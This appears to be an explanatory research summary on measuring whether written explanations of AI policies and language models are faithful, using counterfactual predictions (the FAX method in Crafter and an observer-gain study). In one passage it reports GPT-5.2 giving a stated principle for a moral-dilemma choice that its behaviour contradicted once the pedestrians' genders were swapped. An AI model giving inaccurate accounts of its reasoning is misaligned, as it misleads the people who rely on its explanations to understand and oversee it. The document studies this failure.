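If an explanation is right, it should help someone predict what the policy will do in a new situation. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, use this idea to score written explanations of policies in Crafter, an open-world survival game. They trained three policies with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The test has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question such as "Why does the model craft a pickaxe instead of a sword?" The scoring works as follows:

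1. A language model reads the explanation and picks out claims about how the policy behaves.
2. It writes five predictions, each with a change to the game state and the action the policy should then take.
3. A program makes each change and runs the policy.
4. The score is the share of predictions that match the policy's actions.

The language model chooses the tests, but the policy's own actions determine whether the predictions are correct.

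Kim and colleagues also developed a method, FAX, that checks a draft explanation before anyone reads it. For example, a draft might say that the policy made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the action doesn't change, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim. The average scores were:

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency |
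|---|---|---|
| Raw output of several explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, unchecked | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Asking the language model to reflect on its draft hardly helped, so the improvement seems to come from running the policy. In a separate comparison on identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher than reflection (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). But FAX checks claims with the same kind of state edits that the scoring uses, which probably gives it an advantage. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that an explanation with a few simple claims may get easier tests. They add that they had no control method that could query the policy equally often without checking specific claims.

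Comparing an explanation's predictions with the original policy's actions can detect a wrong rule as well as a wrong list of features. Suppose an explanation says that a delivery robot swerves when its camera reads "clear". The camera is the right feature, so a policy rebuilt from it could learn the correct rule and work perfectly. But the explanation would incorrectly predict the original robot's actions.

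The test can miss omissions, because its predictions come from what the explanation mentions. An explanation that correctly describes only one of a policy's five important features could get a perfect score. A policy rebuilt from that feature alone would probably fail, which would show that the explanation is incomplete.

General knowledge can also produce good predictions. On three standard tables of medical, criminal and credit data, a language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70, where chance is 0.5. Kim and colleagues then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, so that common-sense guesses would be less accurate. The language model's score fell (the paper gives both 0.60 and 0.68), while FAX scored 0.71. Retraining was useful here for testing the benchmark because it changed the classifier without changing the language model's general knowledge.

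Mayne and colleagues account for prior knowledge by counting only how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In most datasets, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Explanations raised the average accuracy of the five language models serving as observers by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model was being explained.

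An explanation can improve predictions without any special access to the model's reasoning. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, 88% to 95% of the normalised gain remained. The model's own explanation was consistently better, but only slightly. Since another model could supply most of the useful information, a high score is only limited evidence that an explanation describes the original model's reasoning.

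Average scores can also hide serious errors. In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians, it chose to swerve.

Some errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For two of the models, Mayne and colleagues estimated the best possible gain, which is what an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve. The limits were 77.8% and 91.0%, while the actual gains were about 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

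Mayne and colleagues use real cases, in which some features may always agree. Kim and colleagues edit the state, so they can separate those features, although an edited state may be unrealistic.
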